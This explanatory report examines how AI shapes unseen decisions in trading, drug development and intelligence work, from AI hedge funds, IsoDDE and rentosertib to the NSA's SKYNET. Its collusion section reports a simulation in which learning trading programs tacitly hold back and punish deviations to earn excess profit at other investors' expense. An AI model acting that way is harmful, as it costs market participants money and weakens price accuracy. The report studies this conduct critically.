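The study is also relevant to the worry that AI will make everyone trade alike. Correlation runs from −1, when two funds' returns move in exactly opposite directions, through 0, when they have no linear relationship, to 1, when they move exactly together. The average correlation between pairs of AI-driven funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for pairs of other funds, so the AI funds appear to have followed quite different strategies. But an average over many months could hide a few bad days on which they all sold at once.

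The study's main limitation is that it covers only funds that describe themselves as using AI. These held about $12 billion in 2024, a little over 1% of US hedge fund assets. Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 was more than three times that amount. Proprietary trading firms have no outside investors to describe a strategy to, so the study misses the firms that probably matter most for prices. Its low correlations therefore don't show whether the models at XTX, Jane Street and Hudson River resemble each other. Inferring a firm's use of AI from its holdings instead would not be simple.

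### Can trading programs learn to collude?

Trading models built by different firms can adapt to each other because they trade in the same market. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates what could happen when several models learn at the same time.

In the simplest version, two traders know exactly what an asset will be worth at the end of the period. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees the total of all these orders, but not who placed them, and raises the price when the total goes up. Other investors ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is below the usual level.

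An informed trader who buys an undervalued asset pushes up the price for both of them. Suppose the asset normally sells for 100, the two traders know that it is worth 112 today, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. Leaving noise aside, the study's formulas give these results:

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | 108 | 16 | 16 |
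| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 106 | 18 | 18 |
| Only A breaks ranks | 4.5 | 3 | 107.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

Both earn more if they both hold back, but each could earn even more if only the other held back. When both hold back, the price is also further from the true value of 112, so it is less informative for everyone else.

Dou and colleagues then let computer programs play the two traders. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. Each program keeps a table with a score, Q, for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last period's price and value and the current value. After each trade, the program updates the score of the order it chose:

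new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α, the weight of the newest experience, was 0.01 in the main experiments, and ρ, the weight of future profits, was 0.95. A program tries random orders at first and increasingly chooses the order with the best score. The two programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs, and each run continued until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

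At every level of noise the researchers tried, the programs earned more on average than competing traders would. They did so in two very different ways.

When the market had little noise and many investors who ignored news, the programs learned to punish each other for not holding back. An unexpectedly large price movement could mean that the other program had stopped holding back. After one, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and somewhat aggressively in the one after, which cut both their profits, then held back again. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial order to the market. On average, the programs did not react when it was 0.25% of their usual order size, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a punishment of about the same strength.

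These programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could make. When the researchers removed the previous period's price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared. The programs evidently needed that price to monitor each other.

This also explains the conditions. If there is a lot of noise, the price reveals little about what the other program did. If few investors ignore news, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's true value from the orders it sees. Informed traders then have to trade so cautiously to hide what they know that they can no longer tell from the price what the others did.

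When there was a lot of noise, or when few investors ignored news, the programs traded less aggressively because they learned badly. If a program places a large buy order when the noise traders happen to be buying too, the price jumps, the program loses money, and its score for large orders drops. It then avoids large orders, so the score stays too low. If a large order does well by luck, its score is too high at first, but the program keeps repeating the order until the luck averages out. Only the errors caused by bad luck persist, and because large orders have the most variable results, the programs gradually stop placing them. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". When they added an artificial order in a high-noise market, the programs did not react at all.

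When the researchers let the programs choose how sophisticated their own learning would be, both could settle on the cruder kind, even though a better program should detect that large orders are profitable and take advantage of its more cautious competitor.

In an interview published as Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein said the losers in quiet markets are mainly investors who ignore news, such as amateurs who bet that prices will soon reverse. In very noisy markets, the losers are the noise traders.

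### Is this really collusion?

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the study's use of the word "collusion". According to Brown, colluding means having a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, yet the study's own abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. Brown counted 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in 44 pages.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if together they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain temporarily by deviating, at the others' expense. Economists have long used "tacit collusion" in much the same way. Brown is right that the ordinary word implies more, and competition law usually requires an agreement. Brown's objection is strongest against the "artificial stupidity" result, because two programs that have separately learned to trade cautiously are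 not coordinating in any normal sense. It is much weaker when the programs monitor each other through prices and punish deviations.

Brown's title calls the result just how markets work. Informed traders normally hold back a little to avoid moving the price against themselves, but the study already accounts for that. In the example above, competing traders stop after buying four units each, even though the price is still below the true value. The extra profit comes from holding back further, and other investors lose the same amount whatever this is called.

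Whether anything like this happens in real markets is far more doubtful, and a simulation cannot show it. The simulated traders had identical algorithms and settings, knew the asset's value perfectly and faced the same conditions throughout. The runs took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. The researchers interpret each period as a derivative contract that is about to expire. If one expired every minute of the trading day, 20 million would take about 200 years.

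That comparison is a little unfair, since the programs may have started to hold back long before they passed such a strict test, and real firms can train their models on simulated markets first. But they can't train against their competitors' actual models, which are secret. Dou and colleagues describe the study as a "proof-of-concept". They cite evidence that pricing algorithms have raised prices for ordinary products, but report no such finding for securities.

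The programs in the study also act as speculators trading with a competitive market maker, so the results don't apply directly to XTX or Citadel Securities when they act as market makers. If trading models did learn to limit their trading together, the firms that own them might not know it either, because nobody would have agreed to it.

### Few market makers and fragile markets

XTX's slides describe a danger that doesn't require collusion. If accurate market making takes enormous computing power, new firms will struggle to enter and some existing ones may decide the investment isn't worth it. Very few firms might then be able to compete on the main exchanges, which XTX warns could create "market fragility".

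XTX is probably sincere in suggesting to a central bank that firms like itself could make markets fragile, because the suggestion is poor advertising. However, XTX owns tens of thousands of chips and has an interest in convincing potential competitors that they would need as many. Its warning is also still a prediction, which it presents as one possible inference.

The fewer market makers a market has, the harder it is to replace one that stops trading. If there are 20 of equal size and one stops, the others can replace it by each trading about 5% more. If there are only four, the remaining three each have to trade 33% more, probably when prices are unusually hard to forecast.

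When a market maker's forecasts fail, better-informed traders buy from it too cheaply and sell to it at too high a price. It can protect itself by widening its spread, offering smaller amounts or stopping trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The regulators' joint report, which took almost five months, found that many automated trading systems had paused because of the sudden price movements. With so few orders left, some shares briefly traded for a cent. This happened before deep learning became common in trading, but a firm that uses it has the same reason to pause.

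More recent evidence is limited but fairly reassuring. When American tariffs shook markets in April 2025, XTX's direct trading in European shares rose above €1 billion a day for the first time, compared with a daily average of €693 million over the year, according to Teleborsa. XTX evidently kept trading, but we can't tell from the volume how wide its spreads were. 星島日報 also describes Citadel Securities as a supplier of liquidity in disorderly markets.

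The firms also have a strong incentive to keep trading, because volatile markets are very profitable for them. Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* reports that the firm's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, more than triple that of a year earlier. *Flow market-maker of the year*, an award profile on the trade site Risk.net, says critics were wrong to argue that Citadel Securities could not hold as much risk as a bank because it had much less capital, though an award profile is likely to favour its subject.

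A proprietary trading firm has no outside investors who might demand their money back in a panic, which helps it hold its positions. But it may still have lenders. Jane Street was preparing to issue $14.6 billion of bonds when its July loss became known.

That loss also led Jane Street to close much of its risk in the areas where it had lost money and, according to the internal note that Doherty and colleagues quote, to reduce risk-taking in other strategies. The same capital supports a firm's stake in an AI hedge fund and its largely separate business of quoting share prices, so a bad investment could make the firm a less willing market maker. The report does not say that this happened. If Jane Street had quoted less in July, investors might have noticed that some trades cost slightly more, but they could not have told which firm was quoting less.

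## How can AI decide which drugs are pursued without anyone outside knowing?

Drug development has a better public record than trading, because companies must test a medicine in people and get a regulator's approval before selling it. But the record begins years after the first decisions, and it mostly covers the projects that companies chose to continue. A model that influenced those early decisions can shape a company's whole range of drugs before outsiders know any of them exist.

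### From drug target to approval

A company first picks a disease and a drug target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease. Models can rank thousands of proteins by combining genetic studies, measurements of diseased tissue and published papers.

The company then needs a molecule that changes what the protein does. Laboratories traditionally look for one by testing large collections of existing compounds. A Chinese technology report, 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), says these collections hold between 100,000 and a billion compounds, out of about 10^60 possible drug-like molecules. A generative model can propose molecules that nobody has made.

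Other models predict how each molecule would behave, starting with its binding affinity, which is how strongly it sticks to the drug target. The established method is to simulate the physics, but *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026) notes that each prediction takes expert preparation and many hours of processor time. A trained model can be far faster. A molecule that binds well must also dissolve, reach the right tissue and leave the rest of the body unharmed. Models predict these properties too, and chemists change or drop the molecules that score badly.

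Researchers test the remaining candidates in cells and animals, where AI can help choose doses and examine tissue samples. Human trials have three main phases. Phase 1 mostly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 tests it in larger groups. AI can help pick hospitals for the trials and find suitable patients. It can also draft parts of the application for approval.

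| Stage | What outsiders normally learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of drug target | Nothing, unless the company publishes a paper or announces a partnership | Often years later |
| Search for molecules | The structures in a patent application | 18 months after the first filing |
| Prediction of properties | A few selected results, if any | When it suits the company |
| Animal tests | Selected results in papers and talks, while regulators get the full file | Around the start of human trials |
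| Human trials | The drug's name, the disease and the trial's design, and later the results | In the US, within 21 days of the first patient joining, for most trials after phase 1 |
| Approval | The regulator's review of the evidence | After the decision |

The public records on a drug don't have to mention AI. Patents rarely describe how a company found the molecule, trial registries don't require sponsors to report who or what chose its target, and regulators assess whether the drug is safe and works. The public file on an approved medicine can therefore be complete and accurate without revealing that a model picked it out of a million alternatives.

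### Diseases not pursued and molecules dropped

The table covers only drugs that moved forward. When a company drops a molecule before filing a patent, it normally publishes nothing about it, and if the company never worked on a disease, there was no project to cancel.

Suppose a company designs 1,000 molecules, of which 50 would make good drugs, and can afford to make only 100. Its model picks 100, and laboratory tests show that 30 of them are good. The company is pleased, because picking at random would have found about five. But the other 20 good molecules are among the 900 it did not make. To discover this, the company would have to make some of the rejects, and a sample of 90 would contain only about two good ones. Few companies would pay for that, so the company may never learn how many good molecules its model rejected. In that case, outsiders could not learn it from anything the company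 disclosed.

AI can influence the choice of disease in a similar way. If a model ranks drug targets by how much evidence supports them, targets for a poorly studied disease will tend to score low because little data has been collected. Patients would see only that no company is working on their disease, which was probably also true before AI.

Companies dropped projects in private long before they had AI, and chemists have their own biases. A model affects the outside world if it chooses better or worse than people did, or if many companies rely on similar models. Ten research teams that would have rejected different molecules on their own hunches will all reject the same ones if they follow the same model. This is an inference from how ranking works, and nobody has measured it.

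Some evidence suggests that drug developers are crowding around the same targets. Bruce Booth of the investment firm Atlas Venture counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets, according to a Wall Street Journal column that ran in the Hindustan Times as *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. Booth expects AI to make the crowding worse. AI didn't start it, since companies have always followed each other into promising areas.

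### AlphaFold 3, first published without code

The best-known AI models in drug research have become steadily more closed. Other researchers could download and modify AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs, which makes it much more useful to a drug company. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a London company that Alphabet owns and spun out of DeepMind in 2021 to design drugs.

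*Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code, and researchers could use it only through a website. In the open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that the site allowed ten predictions a day and would not accept new drug-like molecules, although predictions about such molecules were among the paper's central claims. Even if the site had accepted them, screening 10,000 molecules at that rate would have taken nearly three years. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, but Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning it into a working program would take months.

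Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The journal's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that *Nature* allows exceptions to its code-sharing policy and considers factors such as biosecurity, as Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reported. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the protest, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

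On 11 November 2024, six months after publication, the developers released AlphaFold 3's code and weights for academic use (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). The terms restrict the weights to non-commercial organisations such as universities (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). Academics could now check the model properly, but rival drug companies still could not use it to design medicines.

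Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that a scientific journal had given credibility to claims nobody could test. They thought the level of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". Isomorphic announced its next model on its own website.

### Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs released a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. IsoDDE, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, is a set of models that predict how possible drugs and proteins interact. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* lists the main results.

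| Task | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein, in the cases least like the training data | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Fitting an antibody to its target very accurately | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Binding affinity, FEP+ 4 test | 0.85 | Physics simulation: 0.78 |
| Binding affinity, OpenFE test | 0.73 | Physics simulation: 0.72 |
| Binding affinity, CASP16 test | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
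| Finding places on a protein where a drug could bind | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| The same, for places hidden until a drug binds | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The affinity scores are correlations between predicted and measured values, and the last two rows use a different score. A perfect score is 1 in both cases. Boltz-2 is an open model developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and P2Rank is a widely used open tool.

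IsoDDE's lead over other methods varies a lot between tests. It roughly doubled AlphaFold 3's success on unfamiliar molecules, which is where new drugs are likely to be. On the OpenFE test it performed about as well as physics simulation, though it is much faster and needs no experimentally measured structure. It was better than P2Rank at finding hidden binding sites but still missed many.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) also described a test on cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years, researchers thought cereblon had one main place for a drug to bind, until a laboratory study found a second. IsoDDE predicted both from the protein's sequence alone. The laboratory had already found the second site, so the test shows what IsoDDE could have discovered, and the company has not named any site that IsoDDE found first.

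Isomorphic withheld most of what another team would need to reproduce IsoDDE, including the models' design, the training procedure and the contents of the training data. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi said in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. AlQuraishi, who is building open versions of AlphaFold, nevertheless called IsoDDE a major advance. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the company had no plans to reveal how.

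Outsiders therefore can't tell why IsoDDE is better. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that IsoDDE's developer had tried hard to get access to drug firms' private data, which might explain some of the improvement. Pandit and colleagues left IsoDDE out of their comparison of affinity models for this reason. If one model has trained on more relevant measurements than another, a better score doesn't mean it has a better method.

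Results from the STORM model suggest that affinity measurements matter a great deal. STORM doesn't use the three-dimensional shapes of molecules and relies instead on the known affinities of similar ones. Using only public data, it matched or beat Boltz-2 on several tests and was more than 100,000 times faster. A company with a large private store of affinity measurements could presumably do better.

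Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential to IsoDDE, because his team was still making large gains with public data. Five months later, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Aureka AI Research, 2026) supported that view for one of the tasks, fitting antibodies to their targets. The paper presents OpenDDE, an open model trained on public collections of structures. OpenDDE was correct in 70.0% of the antibody cases on a test called FoldBench, compared with 75.6% for IsoDDE and 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. If the tests were run alike, OpenDDE closed about four-fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE.

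That makes the published part of IsoDDE's lead look fairly short-lived, at least for predicting structures, but OpenDDE does not yet predict affinity. Isomorphic also said its February results showed "a subset" of the engine's abilities, and it has kept developing the engine since, so nobody outside the company can say how large the lead is now.

### What Isomorphic is using it for

The engine is publicly known, and Isomorphic wrote in February that its drug designers were using it every day. But outsiders can't see its effect, because the company hasn't named any drug candidates, as The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes. Isomorphic does discovery work for Eli Lilly and Novartis on drug targets that none of the three has disclosed. Lilly paid $45 million upfront, and later payments could reach $1.7 billion.

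In an article for its fifth anniversary, Isomorphic showed results for a drug target it called only "Target D". According to 新智元's enthusiastic account, a designer gives the engine a list of requirements, such as how selective and soluble the molecule should be, and an AI agent searches for two to four days. The molecules it designed did better in laboratory tests than reference molecules that took human experts three to five years. Other chemists don't know which protein the target is, so they can't tell how good those reference molecules were.

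Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in November that it had raised another $5 billion. It mentioned positive results before human trials, in cancer and immune diseases, but again named no drug. Two days later, Isomorphic Labs (2026) and the drug company MSD (Merck in North America) announced that they would work on "an oncology target of strategic importance". MSD will run the animal and human tests. If the work succeeds, a trial registry will eventually list a new MSD cancer drug, but if it fails, the public may never learn which protein the companies chose.

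Drug companies usually keep their targets secret and say nothing about failed candidates. Isomorphic would disclose about as little whether the engine were transforming its research or barely helping.

### Training on data that companies keep private

MSD is also supplying some of its own data for IsoDDE to use in their joint project. Jaderberg told Scientific American that Isomorphic has several versions of the engine, including partner versions that use different data. Even the published scores may therefore not apply to the version used to choose a given molecule.

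Drug companies have a lot of data that nobody else can see, much of it about molecules they dropped. Unpublished data on failed molecules can still help train a model to predict which molecules to avoid. No company wants to hand such data to its competitors, so some use federated learning. Each company trains a copy of a shared model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

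*MELLODDY* (2023), by Heyndrickx and colleagues, describes a project of the same name in which ten large drug companies trained AI models on more than 2.6 billion private measurements of over 21 million molecules. By comparison, Pandit and colleagues had 1.7 million public measurements of 934,000 molecules. The measurements are not equivalent, since the companies included cruder screening results, but the private collection covered more than 20 times as many molecules.

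All ten companies got better models than they could train alone. The gains were largest for predicting safety and how the body processes a drug, and they levelled off as the data grew. This is good evidence that pooling data helps, but that a huge amount of secret data doesn't necessarily produce a much better model.

In a newer group, the AI Structural Biology consortium, drug companies such as AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson jointly train OpenFold3, an open model in the style of AlphaFold 3, on their private protein structures. The improved model belongs to the members, so an outsider can download the public OpenFold3 and still not know what the companies' version can do.

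In September 2025 Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, a programme that lets smaller biotech companies use some of the models it trained on its own research data. Lilly says the data cost more than $1 billion to produce. In return, the companies contribute to further training, again through federated learning. Lilly has also bought a supercomputer with more than 1,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, and in January 2026 Lilly and Nvidia announced a joint laboratory in which they would invest up to $1 billion over five years.

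TuneLab spreads Lilly's knowledge, which is probably good for small firms that could never afford the experiments, but it could also spread the gaps in that knowledge. If many firms drop molecules because the same model predicts toxicity, the model's mistakes will affect all of them, and no registry will show it.

### A drug from AI in a randomised trial

Rentosertib is the clearest case of AI leading to a drug with measured effects in patients. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, used one set of models to pick a protein called TNIK as a drug target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. It used another set to design rentosertib, which blocks TNIK. Unlike most companies, Insilico has published a detailed account of both steps.

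*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China. Patients were randomly assigned a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

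The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on the placebo (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

The difference is about 119 ml, which would be impressive if it lasted. But the uncertainty, roughly calculated from the two intervals, is around 125 ml either way, so the true difference could be close to 250 ml or slightly below zero. The trial was also short, and it tested three doses, which makes it more likely that one would look good by chance. A larger and longer trial would have to confirm the result.

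Because the trial compared rentosertib with a placebo, even a perfect result would show only that the drug works, not how AI compares with human chemists. Researchers already knew of TNIK and had made molecules that block it for cancer research, so a person might eventually have tried blocking it to treat fibrosis. Still, AI is documented to have proposed both this target and this molecule, and 54 patients took the drug as a result.

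### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) covers the trials that companies specialising in AI had completed by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 molecules (88%) succeeded, compared with a historical average of between 40% and 65%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

The phase 1 result is encouraging and makes sense, because models that predict toxicity and absorption should mostly help a drug pass its first safety tests. The phase 2 result doesn't show much either way, because four successes among only ten molecules are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

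Most drugs that fail in patients bind to their target proteins, according to the Wall Street Journal column, but blocking those proteins doesn't help the patients. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but researchers often still don't know which lock to open. If that is right, better molecules alone will do little to help drugs succeed in phase 2 trials.

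The count also depends on what people call an AI drug. Schrödinger, a company that sells software combining physics simulation with machine learning, helped design a psoriasis pill that Takeda has submitted for approval in the US. "The problem is you didn't hear about it, because we weren't calling it AI," said its chief executive, Ramy Farid. When established drug companies use AI without saying so, their drugs are counted in the historical average with which AI companies are compared. Studies of hedge funds that describe themselves as using AI have the same weakness.

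Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, expects moderate gains. He thinks AI could cut the average development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade, and hopes 12% of the drugs entering human trials will win approval, up from 8%. Companies would then need to test about eight drugs in people for each one approved, instead of 12 or 13. Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's board and Novartis is a customer of Isomorphic, so his forecast is unlikely to be biased against AI.

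### Overstatement and silence

Young biotech companies have a strong reason to exaggerate what AI does for them. Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, and the last round reportedly valued it at $50 billion. It has not yet given a drug to a person. Schrödinger, which has helped produce a drug that is nearly on the market, is worth less than $2 billion. Investors are paying for what they expect AI to do, so a company that plays down its AI could lose a lot of money.

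Forecasts can also slip. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that the company expected to begin its first human trials by the end of the year. In November it said only that it was "gearing up for clinical trials". A delay of some months is ordinary in drug development and doesn't mean the engine has failed.

For many companies, then, the public probably hears too much about AI. This weakens the idea that companies that stay silent are hiding a large effect. A drug company that says nothing about its models may have tried them and found them only slightly useful. It may also regard them as ordinary software, as Schrödinger's customers evidently did, or worry about who counts as the inventor.

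Drug development has a safeguard that trading lacks. A company cannot profit much from a secret way of finding better medicines until it tests and sells them, and it has to do both in public. If AI were making a company far more successful, its drugs should pass phase 2 and phase 3 trials unusually often. But that pattern could take most of a decade to appear, and outsiders would still learn nothing about the diseases the company had passed over.

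### Who found the enzyme?

Even when a company announces an AI discovery, it can be hard to tell what the AI contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

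Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

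Both sides could be telling the truth. Two groups that search the same kind of data for systems like CRISPR may well find the same one, and Claude's agents could have done so without any help from Copenhagen. The finished discovery looks the same whether or not Anthropic's staff knew roughly where to look. If they did know, the agents deserve less of the credit, even if nobody saw the Copenhagen team's work.

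Claude's share of the work would be easier to judge from the instructions people gave the agents, the order in which the agents searched and the results staff told them to follow up. Dated records from Copenhagen could show who found the system first, but not how Anthropic found it. Such evidence would be even harder to get from a drug company, because its rivals would normally see only the molecule it patented and would have no reason to ask how many others a model had rejected.

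## How does AI shape intelligence work before the public learns of it?

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read or listen to, so they use software to select what reaches an analyst. They can act on a model's output for years without admitting that the model exists, and the people they single out may never learn why. A drug company, by contrast, eventually has to show its product to regulators and patients.

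### From collection to decision

An agency first collects raw material, such as phone records, intercepted calls, satellite images and web pages. Software then filters it, discarding what is obviously useless and making the rest searchable. Since the early 2000s the NSA and GCHQ have worked closely together on software that analyses speech, according to about:intel, a European website on intelligence policy. Such software can transcribe a call, translate it and recognise who is speaking. In 2012 the NSA spent $34 million on research into language analysis.

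Next, a model ranks what is left, for example by how closely each phone's movements resemble those of known smugglers. An analyst examines the top of the list, compares it with other sources and writes a report. Someone with authority then decides what to do, which may mean more surveillance, an arrest or an air strike.

### Choosing what people look at

Suppose an agency intercepts 100,000 calls a day and its analysts can listen to 500. A model scores every call and sends them the 500 highest-scoring ones. The analysts make every decision about what to report, but only from those 500. If an engineer adjusts the model and a call drops from 490th place to 510th, nobody will hear it. The analysts won't notice the change, because their queue is as full as before.

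When a model ranks calls for review, analysts can correct only one kind of mistake. They waste a few minutes on an innocent call that ranks too high, but they never find out about an important call that ranks too low, just as a drug company rarely learns which good molecules its model rejected. The model may also learn from the calls that analysts marked as important, in which case it will rank similar calls higher and reinforce its initial biases.

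People tend to trust software too much, even for the items they do see. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes studies of "automation bias" in which people kept relying on automated output even when other information contradicted it. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former adviser to the US National Security Council, argues that machines now shape decisions before they reach a human. An analyst can resist that influence much better with an hour and the original recordings than with 20 seconds and a score.

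### SKYNET

In June 2012 the NSA prepared top-secret slides about SKYNET, a project to find al-Qaeda couriers from the way they used their phones. The Intercept published the slides, which Snowden had leaked, as *SKYNET* almost three years later, on 8 May 2015.

SKYNET used metadata, the records of when and where a phone is used and which numbers it contacts, so it did not need to listen to calls. For about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan, the NSA calculated 80 features, such as how many calls a phone received each day and how often it travelled. The slides, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation also hosts as NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), then describe a test of a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no questions.

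The NSA had only seven phones of known couriers to train the model on. To test the model, it left out one phone at a time, trained on the other six and checked whether the model could pick out the missing phone from among 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which the NSA assumed all belonged to innocent people. When the NSA set the threshold so that the model missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The NSA then added phone numbers taken from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

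These rates sound tiny, but 55 million is a very large number:

- 55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 innocent phones
- 55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 innocent phones

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* both gave the figure of 99,000. The arithmetic is right but uses the rate from before the NSA improved the model.

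Even the better rate leaves a serious problem, because real couriers are so rare. Suppose 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers and the model found half of them.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged | Couriers' phones flagged | Chance that a flagged phone is a courier's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 50 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 50 | About 1 in 90 |

A list like this could still help decide which phones to examine further, since odds of 1 in 90 are far better than 1 in 550,000, but it would be a terrible basis for arresting or killing anyone.

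The rates are also unreliable. A rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones is only eight phones, and finding about half of seven couriers is compatible with a true success rate between roughly 10% and 90%. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the algorithm.

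The NSA may not have used the threshold from the test. When it ran the model on all 55 million phones, it looked at the 500 with the highest scores and found that it was already monitoring 21 of them. A random 500 would have included 0.64 monitored phones on average. The model therefore found phones that interested the NSA, but it was trained partly on the agency's reports, so it would favour phones like those the agency was already monitoring.

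Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that the NSA thought belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda who worked for Al Jazeera. The model had correctly found someone who behaved like a courier, because a journalist who reports on al-Qaeda travels to many of the same places as its couriers and has similar reasons to communicate carefully. The result was therefore not really a technical error, as about:intel argues.

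The NSA called its findings preliminary, and the slides don't show whether it ran SKYNET routinely, put anyone under surveillance because of a score, or passed names to people who ordered drone strikes. Privacy International's headline about thousands of deaths is therefore conjecture. Popular Science was more cautious, noting that outsiders didn't know whether the NSA had refined, used or discarded the method.

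### Sable Spear

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US military, announced one of its AI projects itself. On 19 August 2019, Brian Drake, its director of artificial intelligence, told a conference in Tampa about Sable Spear, a project to find foreign suppliers of synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. Van Dam (2019) covered the speech for the military's own news service in *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis*. Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019) reported that the group behind the project scanned millions of websites and was giving law enforcement agencies more solid tips than they could handle.

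Fortune (2024) later reported that Sable Spear had found twice as many companies and five times as many people in the illegal or suspicious trade as human analysts had found alone. US officials shared the results with the Chinese authorities and urged them to act. The figures come from the people who ran the project. A longer list of suspects is an improvement only if most of them are guilty, and Fortune's figures don't measure that.

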